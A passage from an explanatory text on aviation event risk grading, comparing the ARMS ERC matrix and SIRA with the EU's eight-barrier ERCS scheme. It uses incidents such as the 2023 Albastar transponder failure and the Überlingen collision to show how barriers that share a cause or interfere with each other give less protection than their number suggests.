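Analysts may disagree about which grade applies. Nisula criticised older risk matrices because people understand words such as "severe" and "occasional" differently, and warned that guidance should not be too vague. The same criticism could apply to "limited" and "minimal". The examples help with events that closely resemble them, but for a less familiar event an analyst has to decide what counts as a "considerable" margin.

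Research at a large European airline suggests that expertise does not remove the problem. Karanikas and Kaspers (2016), in *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, report that ten accident investigators showed low to moderate agreement when assessing the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of twelve real events. In a separate exercise on weighting the judgements of fourteen experienced pilots, only four could serve as reliable experts. This is indirect evidence about the columns, because the investigators rated outcomes and overall risk, not the effectiveness of barriers. But it weakens ICAO's assurance that subject experts make the barrier assessment far less subjective.

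Smith found the same weakness in the wider group of methods in which assessors imagine how an event could have become an accident. Their scores may vary because the exercise is subjective. DNV examined 26 scoring methods from aviation, rail, nuclear power, healthcare and other industries for Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board. It then developed a method that combines the actual consequences, the possible consequences and a score for barrier effectiveness. After a workshop with potential users, DNV added several of their suggestions for reducing the variation, though Smith gives no figures for how much they helped.

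Airlines can reduce the disagreement before any event occurs. ICAO says an organisation needs a barrier model suited to its own work before it can use the ERC, and Chakib recommends a good understanding of the barriers in typical scenarios. An agreed list of barriers to mid-air collisions makes it less likely that one analyst will forget the transponder and so disagree with another. Analysts may still disagree about how effective a pilot's lookout is at preventing a collision with a microlight.

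Analysts should record the barriers they considered and their reasoning along with the column they chose. According to Nisula, one advantage of the ARMS approach is that it makes subjective judgements visible and open to debate. For a single event, that depends on what the analyst writes down. If a database entry contains only "minimal", a colleague can't tell whether the analyst overlooked a barrier or considered it and found it weak.

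## When several barriers protect less than their number suggests

Three independent barriers that each miss one case in ten let through only one in a thousand, but real barriers often share equipment, data or people, so they aren't independent. Before rating an event as lower risk because many barriers remain, the analyst has to consider how likely each barrier is to fail once the ones before it have failed.

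### The arithmetic of shared failures

For three barriers, independent or not, the chance that all of them fail is

*P*(first fails) × *P*(second fails, given that the first failed) × *P*(third fails, given that the first two failed)

A longer list adds one more factor of the same kind for each barrier. If the barriers are independent, the conditions make no difference and the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now suppose that the second barrier misses half of what the first misses, and the third misses 80% of what both miss. The result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, or one case in 25. Out of 1,000 dangerous cases, the numbers that get through are:

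| Cases that get past | Independent barriers | Overlapping barriers |
|---|---|---|
| The first barrier | 100 | 100 |
| The first and second | 10 | 50 |
| All three | 1 | 40 |

Testing each barrier separately would not reveal that their misses overlap. The second barrier may also miss 50 of the 900 cases that the first one catches, which brings its total to 100. The third may miss 60 of the 950 cases that at least one of the first two catches, which also brings its total to 100. Each barrier then misses one case in ten, but together they let through forty times as many cases as independent barriers would.

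Overlap is worst when all three barriers miss the same 100 cases, because the second and third then add nothing. Barriers can also protect better than they would if they failed independently, when one is designed specifically for the cases the others miss. If the third barrier let through only 1% of what got past the first two, all three together would miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one case in 2,000.

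A rare fault that disables every barrier at once has a similar effect. Suppose such a fault is present in 1% of cases, and otherwise three independent barriers each miss one in ten. The chance that all fail is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. A fourth barrier that depends on the same equipment as the others reduces this only to about 1.0%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault, so fixing the fault or adding a barrier that does not depend on that equipment would help more.

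Some barriers have usually failed already in an event, and whatever made them fail can also weaken the ones that remain. If a crew descended too low because both pilots were exhausted, the same exhausted pilots must respond to the ground-proximity alarm. The analyst should therefore rate how well the alarm and the climb that follows it would work with an exhausted crew rather than an average one.

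### One transponder, several barriers

The airborne collision-avoidance system (TCAS), controllers' radar screens, and the ground computers that warn of conflicts all rely on transponder replies, which include an aircraft's identity and altitude. In the microlight encounter, a missing transponder would have affected both radar separation and the airliner's collision warning.

The *Operational Safety Study* (2014) by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, lists seven barriers against a mid-air collision, the last of which is "providence". A complete transponder failure does not affect the first two, airspace design and balancing traffic against capacity. It weakens or disables the next four: traffic planning, the controller's routine separation of aircraft, last-minute intervention by the controller, and collision avoidance by the crew. The pilots can still look out of the window,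 but according to the study, this is unlikely to be very effective for airliners.

A transponder failure over France on 21 July 2023 made several barriers ineffective at once. BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 737-809 registered EC-NGC operated by Albastar* (2025), the French investigators' final report, describes a 737 with 191 people on board whose transponder stopped replying in cruise. About twenty minutes later, the 737 crossed in front of an Embraer 190 at the same level. They were 2.6 nautical miles apart, where the rules required 5. The controllers had no radar track of the 737, their conflict alert could not detect it, and the Embraer's TCAS did not display it. According to the investigators' conclusions in AeroInside's *Albastar B738 near Paris on Jul 21st 2023, radar contact lost* (2025), the fault was in a transistor that the designers had given too little margin for heat.

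The controllers' screens showed warnings that the track had gone. The controller in charge of the traffic deleted the marker with a mouse click about three minutes after it appeared, and the planning controller did the same less than a minute later. The two had just spent a quiet spell talking to each other, and both were used to deleting such markers because most of them were harmless, so the second controller was not an independent check on the first. Controllers in the next sector moved the warning window aside too. Counting the four controllers as four independent barriers would have greatly overstated the protection they provided.

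However, some barriers still worked, at least partly, after the transponder failed. The 737 could still receive signals, so its own TCAS showed the Embraer and calculated that there was no threat of collision. If the aircraft had been closer, the TCAS could have advised the 737's crew to climb or descend, though without coordinating with the Embraer. A military controller also noticed the 737 on primary radar, which detects an aircraft's echo and needs no reply from a transponder. This was a separate source of information, but the civil controllers found the 737 again only after the two aircraft had passed. An analyst should therefore check what each barrier needed and what it still had, rather than discount every barrier connected with the transponder.

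Incorrect data can be harder to deal with than missing data. On 12 January 2022, a faulty computer in a Cessna CitationJet produced the wrong altitude. AIN's *Citation's Erroneous Altitude Data Led to Near-collision* (2023) reports that the controller believed the Citation was safely separated from an Embraer 170, and that the Embraer's TCAS gave no warning. The aircraft came within 1.5 nautical miles horizontally and 665 feet vertically, according to *E170 / C525, en-route, south of Auxerre France, 2022*. The TCAS was working normally, so an inspection would have found nothing wrong with it. It and the controller's radar display both relied on the same wrong altitude, and AI filters can share errors in the same way.

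Voice reports can replace some of what a transponder provides, unless the radio fails too. In July 2025, BEA reported on three incidents in which the radio, transponder and collision avoidance all failed or worked poorly at the same time. An analyst who listed voice reports as an independent fallback for those flights would have repeated the mistake of counting barriers as separate when they can fail together.

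### When one barrier works against another

Two barriers can also interfere with each other while both are working. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory within about two seconds, while the Tupolev's crew kept descending as the controller had instructed. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's advisory, killing all 71 people on board.

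*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators at BFU, lists two immediate causes, the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS advisory. It also lists systemic causes. The rules and instructions on TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory", and the management of the air navigation service had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. A second controller on the roster therefore might not have been at a screen.

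MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the BFU's conclusion that both crews would have avoided the collision by obeying TCAS. The controller's instruction came too late to guarantee the required separation, but it might have moved the Tupolev below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. Together, the instruction and the Boeing's TCAS advisory sent both aircraft down.

Multiplying fixed failure rates can't show an added barrier raising the risk, because each rate is at most one and another factor can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. But a barrier that interferes with another changes the other's failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TCAS alone would fail in one conflict out of ten. A controller who intervenes late resolves half of the conflicts, but in the other half the instruction confuses the crew and raises the failure rate of TCAS to four in ten. The chance that both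 fail is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is twice the risk with TCAS alone.

A clear priority rule can prevent the contradiction. In November 2003, ICAO amended its regulations so that a TCAS advisory to climb or descend takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The rule is sensible because the two aircraft's systems can coordinate their manoeuvres within seconds, but it makes bad data more dangerous. EUROCONTROL considers incorrect advisories particularly concerning because crews must follow them over the controller's instructions.

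Checking each barrier on its own would not have revealed the conflict at Überlingen. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies* (2026) makes the general point that interactions within a system can matter as much as the reliability of its parts, or more. For an analyst with a list of barriers, this means considering what would happen if two of them acted at once.

### What SIRA multiplies

The ERC leaves the combined effect of the barriers to the analyst's judgement. SIRA, the ARMS group's method for continuing safety issues, puts numbers on it:

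risk = frequency of the trigger × *P*(avoidance barriers fail) × *P*(recovery barriers fail) × severity

Avoidance barriers keep the aircraft out of danger, and recovery barriers, such as TCAS, bring it back to safety. Each class of barrier effectiveness differs from the next by a factor of ten, so the analyst might rate a barrier as failing one time in 10, in 100 or in 1,000.

Conflicting clearances are an example of a safety issue, again with invented numbers. Controllers put two aircraft on conflicting paths once in 10,000 flights. They fail to correct the mistake one time in 100, and TCAS and the pilots' lookout both fail one time in 1,000. Multiplying the three rates gives one collision in a billion flights, and combining that frequency with the severity of a collision gives the risk.

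The calculation is correct if the last rate describes flights on which the controllers have already failed. An analyst is more likely to have a general figure for TCAS, taken from all kinds of encounters. Using that figure assumes that TCAS works just as well when the controllers have missed the conflict. If they often miss conflicts because a transponder has failed, recovery might actually fail one time in 10. The result would then be one collision in ten million flights, a hundred times the calculated rate.

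The same problem can arise inside each group. SIRA uses one failure rate for all the avoidance barriers together and another for all the recovery barriers. An analyst might estimate a group's rate by multiplying the failure rates of its barriers. For the three overlapping barriers in the earlier example, that gives one in 1,000 when the correct figure is one in 25, an error larger than one effectiveness class.

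One solution is to treat the shared cause as the trigger. An airline could assess "transponder stops replying in cruise" as a separate safety issue. The analyst would then use the frequency of transponder failures and rate every barrier for an aircraft that other systems cannot detect. This works well for a known cause with a reasonably clear frequency. It is less useful for fatigue or habit, which affect several barriers by degrees and leave few records of how often they do so.

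In the ERC, the same mistake puts an event in too favourable a column. The description of "effective" mentions several good barriers, so a list of four may look sufficient even when three depend on the same transponder. The grade has no separate probability that could correct the error.

### Barriers that the event did not test

Some remaining barriers were never tested in the event. If the controller separates two aircraft in good time, TCAS never issues an advisory. Smith describes the usual practice as scoring the remaining barriers "that did not fail in the actual event", which includes those that had no chance to fail. The European scheme calls such a barrier "remaining assumed". Leaving it out would make a well-protected flight look as dangerous as an unprotected one. But the event provides no evidence that the barrier would have worked, so the analyst has to get that evidence elsewhere.

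The most basic evidence an analyst needs is that the barrier was there. ACAS II Bulletin's *Aircraft without operational TCAS* (2022) cites a monitoring study in core European airspace, in which 1.4% of TCAS-equipped aircraft, about one in seventy, flew with the system out of service. An analyst who assumes, without checking the aircraft concerned, that TCAS fails only once in 1,000 encounters must be wrong, because TCAS is unavailable more often than that. The aircraft's maintenance records can usually show whether its system was in service.

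Inspections help only if they examine the right thing. After the Albastar flight, a ground check of the TCAS and one of the 737's two transponders found no fault. But BEA found that the transponder checked was not the one the crew had used on the incident flight.

Test data can support a numerical claim, but only with many tests. A barrier that fails one time in ten still has about a 4% chance of passing thirty independent tests in a row (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so thirty successes are reasonable evidence for a failure rate below one in ten. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests also need to resemble the event. The French controllers had trained for transponder failures a few months before the event over Limoges, but the theoretical part of the training assumed that somebody had already identified the failure,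 which was the step they missed.

Earlier events are more realistic than tests, but reports of them are incomplete. The French air navigation service had reported three similar events, each with a radar track missing for more than fifteen minutes. Nobody knew how often controllers had deleted a marker without checking it and without consequence. The service could not calculate a failure rate because it had counted only some of the failures and did not know the total number of cases.

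People may also have stopped using a barrier that works well. The Albastar crew should have reported by radio when it passed a compulsory reporting point, and a call would probably have alerted the controllers to the missing track. In its 2014 work, EUROCONTROL considered position reports an effective way to detect transponder faults. BEA, drawing partly on statements from airline pilots, concluded that the barrier seemed to have become obsolete. Both assessments can be right. If a call would reveal the fault nine times in ten but only one crew in five makes it, the barrier reveals the fault in only 18% of cases.

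### Questions for a list of barriers

An analyst can check any list of remaining barriers with the following questions:

1. What does each barrier need in order to work, such as power, data, a radio or a particular person, and does another barrier on the list need the same thing?
2. Could whatever defeated the earlier barriers also have weakened this one?
3. Which cases does this barrier tend to miss, and would the next one catch them?
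4. If two barriers acted at once, could they give contradictory instructions, and do the people involved know which to follow?
5. Was the barrier fitted, switched on and in normal use that day?
6. If the event did not test it, what evidence shows that it would have worked in those conditions?
7. Would the grade change if this barrier came off the list?

Some answers will be missing because the first grading takes place within a day or two. The analyst can use the last question to decide which missing answers are worth pursuing. If the grade depends on a barrier that nobody has checked, the analyst should choose the less favourable column for now and note what evidence would justify a better one.

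## Turning the ERC grade into a number and an action

The analyst's two answers, about the accident outcome and the remaining barriers, lead to one cell of the ERC matrix and its risk index.

| Accident outcome | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2500 |
| Major accident | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
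| No accident outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With its merged bottom row, the matrix has 13 different values.

### Where the numbers come from

The ARMS group started with accident losses, which it took to be in the ratio 1:5:25 for minor, major and catastrophic accidents, so the first column runs from 2 to 10 to 50. The group used the same ratio for the barriers for the sake of symmetry. In the row for minor injuries, the index therefore rises from 4 to 20 to 100 as the barriers go from limited to minimal to not effective.

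The "effective" column does not follow the pattern. Dividing the 4 by five again would have given 0.8, less than the 1 for an event that could not have become an accident. This may be why the group chose 2, which makes the step from "limited" to "effective" a factor of only about two.

With these ratios alone, 20 and 500 would each appear twice in the matrix and 100 three times. A 2009 diagram that Nisula included in the 2010 slides still has these repeats. In the final matrix, the group added 1 or 2 to the repeated values, giving 21, 101, 102 and 502. This barely changes the size of the index, but it lets a reader work out both of the analyst's answers from the number alone. For example, 500 means a major accident that only luck prevented, while 502 means a catastrophic accident with minimal barriers left.

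This is useful when the number is reported without an explanation. In France, the civil aviation safety authority (DSAC) advises organisations on how to fill in the risk field of an event report. For an ARMS grade, its *Guide classification du risque des comptes-rendus d'événements de sécurité* (2022) requests only the value and makes other details optional.

ARMS (2008) presented an earlier scale, with 30, 100, 300 and 1000 in the top row of the matrix and 3, 10, 30 and 100 in the row for minor injuries. Each step along a row or column changed the index by a factor of about three. The group took the ratio between the later barrier values from accident losses, not from new data on how often barriers fail.

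### Why extra barriers earn little credit

Suppose an analyst rates the barriers between an event and a catastrophic accident as "limited", then finds another independent barrier that would fail only one time in ten. The chance of an accident is a tenth of what the analyst thought. If this moves the event to "effective", the index roughly halves, from 102 to 50. Had the barriers already been rated "effective", the index would have stayed at 50. An event whose assessed outcome is a catastrophic accident cannot score below 50, however many barriers remained, so it always ranks above the A310 fuel spill, which scored 21 for a major accident with limited barriers.

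The scale compresses such differences, as the earlier examples of the hill and the lavatory cigarette show. With the failure rates invented for those examples, the hill was about ninety times as likely as the cigarette to cause an accident. If both accidents are catastrophic, the indices are 502 for the hill and 50 for the cigarette, so the hill's index is only about ten times as high.

In a first grading, an analyst who overlooks a weakness shared by several barriers may choose "effective" when "limited" would be correct, which only halves the index. Choosing "minimal" when only luck prevented an accident divides it by five, so an analyst with little time should focus on the two right-hand columns.

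### What each colour requires

Chakib gives the following actions for the three colours:

- **Red:** investigate the event in depth immediately.
- **Yellow:** investigate the event or assess its risk in more depth.
- **Green:** keep the event in the safety database and use it for continuous improvement.

Chakib adds that a red event "can be considered to be a safety issue". This blurs the group's distinction between an event and the continuing problem behind it. It is better to say that one red event can justify opening a safety issue.

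The fuel spill scored 21, which is yellow, so Nisula concluded that it required further investigation. ICAO describes the colours as three bands that divide the 13 values. If the bands follow the order of the numbers, no value above 21 can be green. Even an event that scores 50, with effective barriers against a catastrophic accident, would then need further investigation.

ICAO lets each organisation move the boundaries, which means deciding how much risk gets immediate attention. For risk matrices in general, ICAO's *Overview of SRM methods and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026) reserves that decision for the highest level of management. The analyst then grades events within the bands management has set.

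According to DSAC, the organisation decides on corrective action by considering the grade along with the rest of its analysis, and it must be able to act at once on the most serious events. If the Dallas overrun were graded red, for example, the airline would know to find out quickly why the brakes failed, but it would need the investigation to learn that it should label hydraulic hoses.

### Revising the grade

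EU law requires organisations to include a risk grade in the reports they send to the authority, but lets them choose the grading method. In France, organisations must send the first grade within 72 hours of learning of the event, even if they find no risk. If there is a potential risk, they send a preliminary analysis within a month and a final one within three months, each with a new grade if the old one no longer fits.

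The Albastar flight shows why a grade might change. An analyst who knew only that the 737 had passed 2.6 nautical miles in front of an Embraer could reasonably have assumed that controllers were watching both aircraft and that both collision-avoidance systems were working. With a mid-air collision as the accident outcome, rating the remaining barriers "limited" would give an index of 102. The investigation found that the controllers had lost track of the 737 and that the Embraer's system could not detect it. Those findings would make "minimal" a better rating and raise the index to 502.

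DSAC also tells organisations to revise the grade in light of any action they have taken. The ERC measures the risk on the day of the event, so later action shouldn't change it, though it could change a grade of future risk. Replacing a faulty transponder in August doesn't reduce the danger to passengers who flew with it in July. New facts about the event should change its index, while the effect of the repair belongs in a SIRA of the continuing safety issue.

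### Adding the indices

According to Nisula, adding up the indices, for instance by route or aircraft type, improves on statistics that only count events. Chakib calls the total the "historic" amount of risk that the organisation took.

Suppose an airline receives these reports from three airports in a year. Airport A had one event in which only luck prevented a catastrophic accident. Airport B had forty events with effective barriers against a catastrophic accident, and airport C had two hundred with effective barriers against minor injuries.

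| Airport | Events | Index of each | Sum | Sum with the 2008 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2500 | 2500 | 1000 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 2000 | 1200 |
| C | 200 | 2 | 400 | 600 |

A simple count of events would put airport C first and airport A last. The sum reverses that order and highlights the one event that almost became a catastrophe. It also shows that airport B deserves attention, though no single event there stands out.

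Airport A's lead is fragile, however. If an investigation finds that a weak barrier remained in its one event, the index drops to 502 and airport B moves well ahead. Using the 2008 values would also put airport B first, even with the same events and the same judgements by the analysts. The event at airport A came so close to an accident that the airline should investigate it regardless of the airport's rank.

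The sum also doesn't show how many flights produced the events. If airport B handled twenty times as much traffic as airport A, its sum per flight would be one twenty-fifth as large. Reporting habits also affect the sum. If staff at airport C start to report twice as many of the small events that already happen there, its sum doubles even though flying there is no more dangerous. A chart of the sums should therefore also show the number of flights and reports, and how many events fell in each colour band.

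One event scored at 2500 can dominate a monthly total, so a fall the following month does not prove that anything improved. An airline can plot such events separately so that they do not hide a slow rise in the others.

### Why the sum is not a probability

The index combines the severity of the accident with the weakness of the barriers, so dividing every index by 2500 to keep it from exceeding 1 would not produce probabilities. An event at 2500 and one at 500 can both be in the "not effective" column, with the same chance of becoming an accident. In that case, the indices differ because one accident would have been catastrophic and the other major.

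The differences between columns also do not represent measured failure rates. An index of 2500 is fifty times an index of 50, but this does not mean luck fails fifty times as often as good barriers do. The two unseen crossings in the earlier example would both score 2500, although one was two hundred times as likely to end in a collision as the other.

The bottom row causes a further problem because each event there adds 1 to the total, although no accident could have followed. As a result, 2,500 reports of harmless delays count as much as one event in which luck prevented a catastrophe. The European scheme avoids this by giving such events a value of zero. An airline that uses the ERC can do the same, because ICAO lets users change the values, or it can leave these events out of the sum.

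The total can still help an airline decide where to look. But it describes risks the airline has already taken, so a forecast requires SIRA.

### When a green result is misleading

A serious failure can get a low grade if the circumstances happened to be harmless. Suppose an airline's maintenance instruction contains a mistake, and mechanics who follow it disable an aircraft's wing ice protection. The crew discovers the fault on a short summer flight in clear air. The ERC grades the event in the circumstances as they were, in which no ice could have formed and no accident could have followed, so the event scores 1 and gets a green grade.

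The grade is correct for that flight. But the airline may have used the same instruction on other aircraft, and one of them could fly into freezing cloud in winter. If the report goes into the database and nobody looks at it again, the airline may not discover the mistake until it causes a much worse event.

The remedy in the ARMS process is to leave the event's grade unchanged and assess the underlying failure as a safety issue. The airline would define the issue as ice protection disabled by the faulty instruction, list the aircraft affected and assess the risk with SIRA.

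In an example with invented numbers, an affected aircraft might head for dangerous icing once in 10,000 flights. The crew's checks and the warning systems miss the fault one time in 100, and the crew then fails to escape the ice one time in 100. Multiplying the three rates gives one crash in 100 million flights. Nisula gives a limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic accident in SIRA, so the risk is ten times the limit, even though the event that revealed it had the lowest possible index.

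If an analyst raised the event's grade to make sure somebody acted, that would bring back the ambiguity of the older matrix and add to the summer total a risk that nobody on the summer flight had faced.

The process works only if someone recognises the wider failure behind a harmless event. Before closing a green report, the analyst should consider whether the same failure could have been dangerous in other weather, on another aircraft or at another airport. If so, the airline should open a safety issue without waiting for similar reports to accumulate.

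### Templates for frequent events

ICAO considers the ERC particularly useful when an organisation must sort a large number of events. Many of the reports are almost identical, and grading each from scratch would take time and add little information. For these, the ARMS group advises using templates. The analyst works out the accident outcome, the barriers and the index once, then applies the result to each matching report.

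A template for harmless bird strikes, for instance, could cover strikes by a single small bird that caused no damage and did not enter an engine. The airline might set the template's index at 2. If a report mentions a flock, an engine vibration or a rejected take-off, the analyst should grade that event separately.

Without the conditions, a template can bring back a weakness of the older matrix. DSAC criticises the ICAO matrix because reports graded with it usually receive a flat-rate classification that ignores the particulars of the event. A template does the same if analysts apply it to every report with "bird strike" in the title.

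A mistake in a template also affects every report graded with it. If the right index for each of two hundred bird strikes in a year was 4, a template value of 2 makes the yearly sum 400 too low. An analyst can check for this by occasionally grading a few reports in full.

The airline should track how often an event happens, even when each report deserves its low grade. DSAC says the depth of analysis should depend on how often an event recurs as well as how serious it is. It also warns that if an organisation keeps prescribing the same action for similar events, the action may not be working.

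## The European scheme with eight weighted barriers

An ERC analyst rates the remaining barriers by choosing one of four columns. An EU authority grading the same event works through a fixed list of eight barriers, adds up the weights of those that count and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 9. The arithmetic is fixed, but the authority still has to decide what each barrier did, and one such decision can change the result a thousandfold.

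### Whom the scheme binds

Two European Commission regulations govern the ERCS. Delegated Regulation 2020/2034 defines the method and has applied since January 2021. Implementing Regulation 2021/2082 has required EASA and the aviation authorities of the Member States to use it since 1 January 2023. Member States had to report on their use of the scheme by 31 March 2026 and must do so again every five years.

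Airlines, airports and maintenance companies may keep their own methods or, as DSAC notes, adopt the ERCS. The authority then reviews the grade in each report, changes it if necessary and endorses a classification that follows the European scheme. Reports from every country go into a shared database, the European Central Repository, so a near-collision over Spain and one over Poland should have comparable scores.

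### The eight barriers and the six labels

The regulation puts the barriers in a "logical sequence", from aircraft design to the last things that can prevent an accident or make it less severe.

| No. | Barrier | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design | Aircraft, equipment and infrastructure, including maintenance | 5 |
| 2 | Tactical planning | Preparation before the flight or other activity | 2 |
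| 3 | Regulations, procedures, processes | Rules that people can understand and do follow, except recovery procedures | 3 |
| 4 | Situational awareness and action | People who notice a hazard and act effectively | 2 |
| 5 | Warning systems | Working alarms and the response to them | 3 |
| 6 | Late recovery | Escape from a potential accident situation | 1 |
| 7 | Protections | "Intangible barriers or providence" that reduce the harm or stop the escalation | 1 |
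| 8 | Low energy | Applies only to ground damage, excursions and injuries | 1 |

The analyst gives the barriers labels from a list of six:

- **Stopped:** the barrier prevented the accident.
- **Remaining known:** the analyst knows that the barrier was still in place.
- **Remaining assumed:** the analyst assumes that it was.
- **Failed known:** the analyst knows that the barrier failed.
- **Failed assumed:** the analyst assumes that it failed, with little or no information.
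- **Not applicable:** the barrier has nothing to do with this event.

### From the stopping barrier to the score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Find the stopping barrier.
2. Ignore every barrier that comes before it in the list.
3. Label the barriers that come after it.
4. Add the weights of the barriers labelled "stopped", "remaining known" or "remaining assumed".
5. Halve the sum, round up, and write the result after the severity letter.

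The regulation gives the last step as a table, in which a sum of 1 or 2 becomes a score of 1, a sum of 3 or 4 becomes a score of 2, and so on up to a score of 9. A high score means a lot of protection was left, and a score of 0 means the accident happened.

Suppose two large airliners come into conflict in the air. The accident outcome is a collision that could kill more than a hundred people, so the severity letter is X, and barrier 8 does not apply. The results below assume that every barrier behind the stopping barrier remained in place.

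| What prevented the collision | Weights added | Sum | Score | Value | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 3 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 | 10 | X5 | 10 | Green |
| Situational awareness | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 | 7 | X4 | 100 | Yellow |
| A warning system | 3 + 1 + 1 | 5 | X3 | 1,000 | Yellow |
| Late recovery | 1 + 1 | 2 | X1 | 100,000 | Red |
| Providence | 1 | 1 | X1 | 100,000 | Red |
| Nothing; the aircraft collided | none | 0 | X0 | 1,000,000 | Red |

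In the first row, for example, a controller follows the rule of checking a flight level before clearing an aircraft to climb to it, and so never issues the dangerous clearance. In the second, the controller has issued the clearance but notices the conflict and turns one aircraft away. In the third, TCAS issues instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

Authorities can add up the values of different events, as airlines do with the ERC index. Each step in the score changes the value by a factor of ten. An S event has half the value of an X event with the same score, an M event a tenth, an I event a hundredth and an E event a thousandth. Authorities may use the colours to show urgency. Values of 5,000 and above are red, values from 50 to 1,000 are yellow, and values of 10 and below are green.

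No row of the table produces X2, because the sum drops from 5 to 2 between the warning system and late recovery. An X2 requires a failure among the barriers behind the one that stopped the event. Suppose the controller notices the conflict and turns one aircraft away, as in the second row, but neither the ground alert nor either aircraft's TCAS was working. The warning systems then count as failed, and the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which gives a score of X2, a value of 10,000 and the colour red. The same action prevented the collision in both cases, but this event's value is a hundred times that of the second row because so little protection remained if the controller had failed. The sum is a numerical way to follow the ARMS group's advice to consider "what was left".

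The values can also be used to check an argument that EASA made for the scheme. *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018) reported that EASA objected to ranking events by the official classes of "accident" and "serious incident". A ground vehicle hitting an aircraft and causing substantial damage is an accident, while a very close near miss in flight is only a serious incident. EASA thought the near miss clearly carried more risk.

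If the damage is rated I, the ground collision scores I0, or 10,000. A near miss between airliners scores 100,000 if it ended in a late recovery or a lucky escape, which places it above the ground collision, as in EASA's ranking. EASA presumably had this kind of near miss in mind. If TCAS resolved the conflict and the later barriers remained, the near miss scores only 1,000 and ranks below the ground collision.

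### An assumed barrier counts in full

A barrier marked "remaining assumed" adds as much to the sum as one marked "remaining known". Analysts often work from short reports, so they will use "remaining assumed" a lot. If an analyst knows only that a controller noticed two converging airliners and turned one away, the analyst has to guess whether the warning systems worked. The event is rated X4, with a value of 100, if the analyst assumes that they did, and X2, with a value of 10,000, if not.

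The regulation has no rule for choosing between the two assumptions. "Remaining assumed" seems a sensible default for a system that is nearly always fitted and working. It is a poor default when the fault behind the event could also have disabled the barrier, as when a failed transponder prevents another aircraft's TCAS from detecting the aircraft. The final score doesn't show that the analyst guessed, whichever assumption was used, so a colleague who reads "X4" in the database also needs the labels.

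Air traffic services handle missing facts differently. They grade events with the Risk Analysis Tool (RAT), a points system that EUROCONTROL's *RAT Guidance Material* (2020) explains. An analyst who lacks the information for a criterion leaves it blank, and each blank lowers a reliability factor. If that factor is 70% or less, the guidance recommends the class "not determined".

That is more candid, but it leaves the event without a grade, which would be awkward for an authority that has to sort every report and find the urgent ones. The authority could keep the ERCS score and get much of the same benefit by recording which labels it assumed and what the score would be if those labels were wrong.

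### Where luck counts

Unlike the ERC, the ERCS gives credit for luck, which counts for one point as "providence" within barrier 7. In slides for a 2023 meeting in Rabat, Pelchen-Medwed noted that in a serious incident one barrier may be left, and that this barrier is sometimes luck.

The two methods therefore draw the line in different places. For a possible collision between airliners, they compare like this:

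| How the event ended | ERC index | ERCS score and value |
|---|---|---|
| A weak last barrier prevented the collision | 502 | X1, 100,000 (late recovery) |
| Only luck prevented the collision | 2500 | X1, 100,000 |
| The aircraft collided | 2500 | X0, 1,000,000 |

The ERC distinguishes a lucky escape from one that depended on a weak last barrier, but a lucky escape and an accident can fall in the same cell because Chakib includes both in the "not effective" column. The ERCS distinguishes a lucky escape from an accident, but not from a late recovery.

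The ERC's distinction is more useful for learning from a single event. It separates a collision prevented by a pilot's last-second turn from one avoided without anyone acting, which tells the airline whether it has a protection it could strengthen. The airline would know about an actual collision without a grade.

The ERC is also more consistent on this point. If two pairs of aircraft cross paths unseen and only one pair collides, the danger beforehand may have been identical, and the ERC can grade both events alike. The ERCS gives the collision ten times the value of the near miss, although its regulation requires a grade for the risk of an event "and not its actual outcome". There is a practical case for the higher value, since most people would expect a yearly total to rise more for a crash than for a near miss.

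The ERCS does separate luck from late recovery where barrier 8 applies. For an excursion, low energy scores the same as the protections, which adds a point. A late recovery then has a sum of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and a score of 2, while a lucky escape has a sum of 2 and a score of 1. For the Dallas overrun, either interpretation gives a red result. An analyst who credits the pilots' use of the thrust reversers as a late recovery gets S2, or 5,000, while one who thinks the paved area beyond the runway prevented something worse gets S1, or 50,000.

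The regulation does not define "providence" or "intangible barriers", and their meaning can change between languages. *Sistemul european de clasificare în funcție de risc*, a Romanian text of the scheme from Moldova's civil aviation authority (Autoritatea Aeronautică Civilă), uses "măsuri preventive" (preventive measures) where the English has "providence". Read literally, this wording excludes luck, so an event that only luck stopped would have a sum of zero and the same score as an actual accident. The Moldovan text also omits "remaining assumed" from its list of labels, though it uses the label later in the calculation.

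### Barriers in a fixed order

The calculation works best when an event meets the barriers in the order they are listed. In the example of the aircraft descending towards a hill in cloud, planning, procedures and the crew's awareness have failed by the time the ground-proximity alarm sounds and the crew responds. Late recovery adds nothing to the sum, because the pilots were unlikely to see the hill in time. The sum is 3 + 1 = 4, which for a large airliner gives X2 and a red grade. This agrees well with the ARMS group's view that almost nothing was left to prevent an accident.

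In other events, the barriers do not act in the listed order. In the Qantas go-around at Sydney, the pilots saw the other aircraft on the runway, so situational awareness was apparently the barrier that stopped the event. They also had no clearance to land, and would probably have gone around anyway because a rule forbids landing without one. That rule belongs under procedures, which come earlier in the list, so an analyst using the ERCS would have to ignore it. With the later barriers intact, the event would score X4. If the rule counted, the sum would be 10 and the score X5, which is green.

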